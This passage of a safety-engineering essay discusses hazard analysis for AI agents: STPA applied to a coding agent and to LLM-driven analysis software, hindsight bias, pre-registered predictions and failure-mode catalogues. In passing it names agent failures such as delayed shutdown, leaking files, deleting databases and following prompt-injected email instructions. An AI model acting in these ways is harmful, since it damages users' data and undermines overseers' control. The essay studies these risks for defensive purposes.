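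Carlucci and colleagues also applied STPA to their coding agent. One unsafe command they found is a shutdown order that comes too late, perhaps because staff are waiting for internal approval or the warning is stuck in a queue. Nothing has broken in either case, so an analyst looking for faulty components could miss the problem. They set traditional FMEA aside for this reason. They add that other analysts working from the same documents would plausibly find different hazards.

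In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give some figures on how much the results depend on the analyst. Their software has language models carry out an STPA. It creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and unsafe possibility, and the model must fill each slot or explain why the combination does not apply. The team also applied STPA to this kind of software, and one hazard they found was that it might email a report before errors in the analysis were resolved.

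They used such hazards to derive eight principles for governing the software, in addition to 21 for its analyses. When the software analysed its own design, a strong pair of models reproduced all eight governance principles and 18 of the other 21. A weaker pair, working from the same four possibilities, reproduced three of the eight and 12 of the 21.

These scores are hard to interpret because the models' instructions already contained the principles and the team counted matching phrases. In a separate comparison, the software listed the most governance hazards when its instructions contained no principles. The team also reports that an earlier jump to full coverage disappeared when they repeated the test under fixed conditions. The experiment supports the need for a capable analyst in STPA more strongly than it supports replacing that analyst with a language model.

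### Hindsight and the case for keeping lists

As with the coverage test, hindsight may make the "send mail" examples look better than they would have in 2020, because an analyst in 2026 has probably heard of agents that leak files or delete databases. The same problem affects a Google pilot study that Mylius cites as supporting evidence. In that study, two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months, and the study concluded that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But if those incidents had already happened, the engineers may have known where to look.

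A better test is to record predictions before the results are known. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes that people who decide whether an AI system is safe enough write down a prediction, and their confidence in it, before seeing each red-team result. They would also predict how the hazards would shift after changes that an expert had kept secret until the test, such as an unvalidated model update or halving the staff who oversee the system.

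The same proposal includes a 90-minute manual search for new objections to the safety case, using six guide words: "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if". "Assumed" could well lead an analyst to the file that Magentic-One's orchestrator wrongly treated as downloaded. However, people choosing guide words in 2026 can draw on earlier failures. The guide words and the four possibilities in STPA are themselves short lists, but such general prompts should go out of date much more slowly than a list of named failures.

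A strong argument for keeping lists is that they take little time to use. A small team can read 34 entries in an afternoon. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) recommends hazard analysis for systems with learned components but acknowledges that it takes substantial time and effort and fits poorly with fast, continuous development. Tetteh and colleagues' software produced between 45 and 183 unsafe commands per system, and someone has to decide which of them matter.

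Lists also contain knowledge that a general method cannot supply. An entry on prompt injection can explain that a model may follow instructions in an email, which is what the analyst of "send mail" was missing. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends taxonomies because they reduce blind spots and give people a shared understanding of the risks. The same work warns that, without empirical data, taxonomies may seem more complete than they are. Adding more past incidents only partly solves this, because incident databases rely mostly on voluntary reports and so may favour cases that attracted attention over the most likely or severe ones.

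A team can get some of the benefits of both by applying the four possibilities first and opening the list afterwards. The analysts write down what could go wrong before the list can narrow their thinking, then use the list to add causes and controls. This order seems sensible given the fault-tree experiments, but those experiments did not test it.

*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) derives risks from the elements of an agent system, using three general failure modes: the agent itself fails, an outsider manipulates it, or a tool or other resource malfunctions. These modes should help a team assess a new tool as soon as it is connected, but "the agent itself fails" is too broad to prompt an analyst to check for sycophancy after a change in training.

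Publishers could also make it easier to tell when an entry no longer applies. Ziosi and colleagues want risk registers to record their scope, their assumptions and every dated change. A failure-mode catalogue could do the same for each entry, including its assumptions about the model's output, training and connections. For example, the 2019 entry on reprogramming could have stated its assumption that the attacker sends the query. A team would then have had a reason to reopen the entry when its assistant began reading other people's emails.
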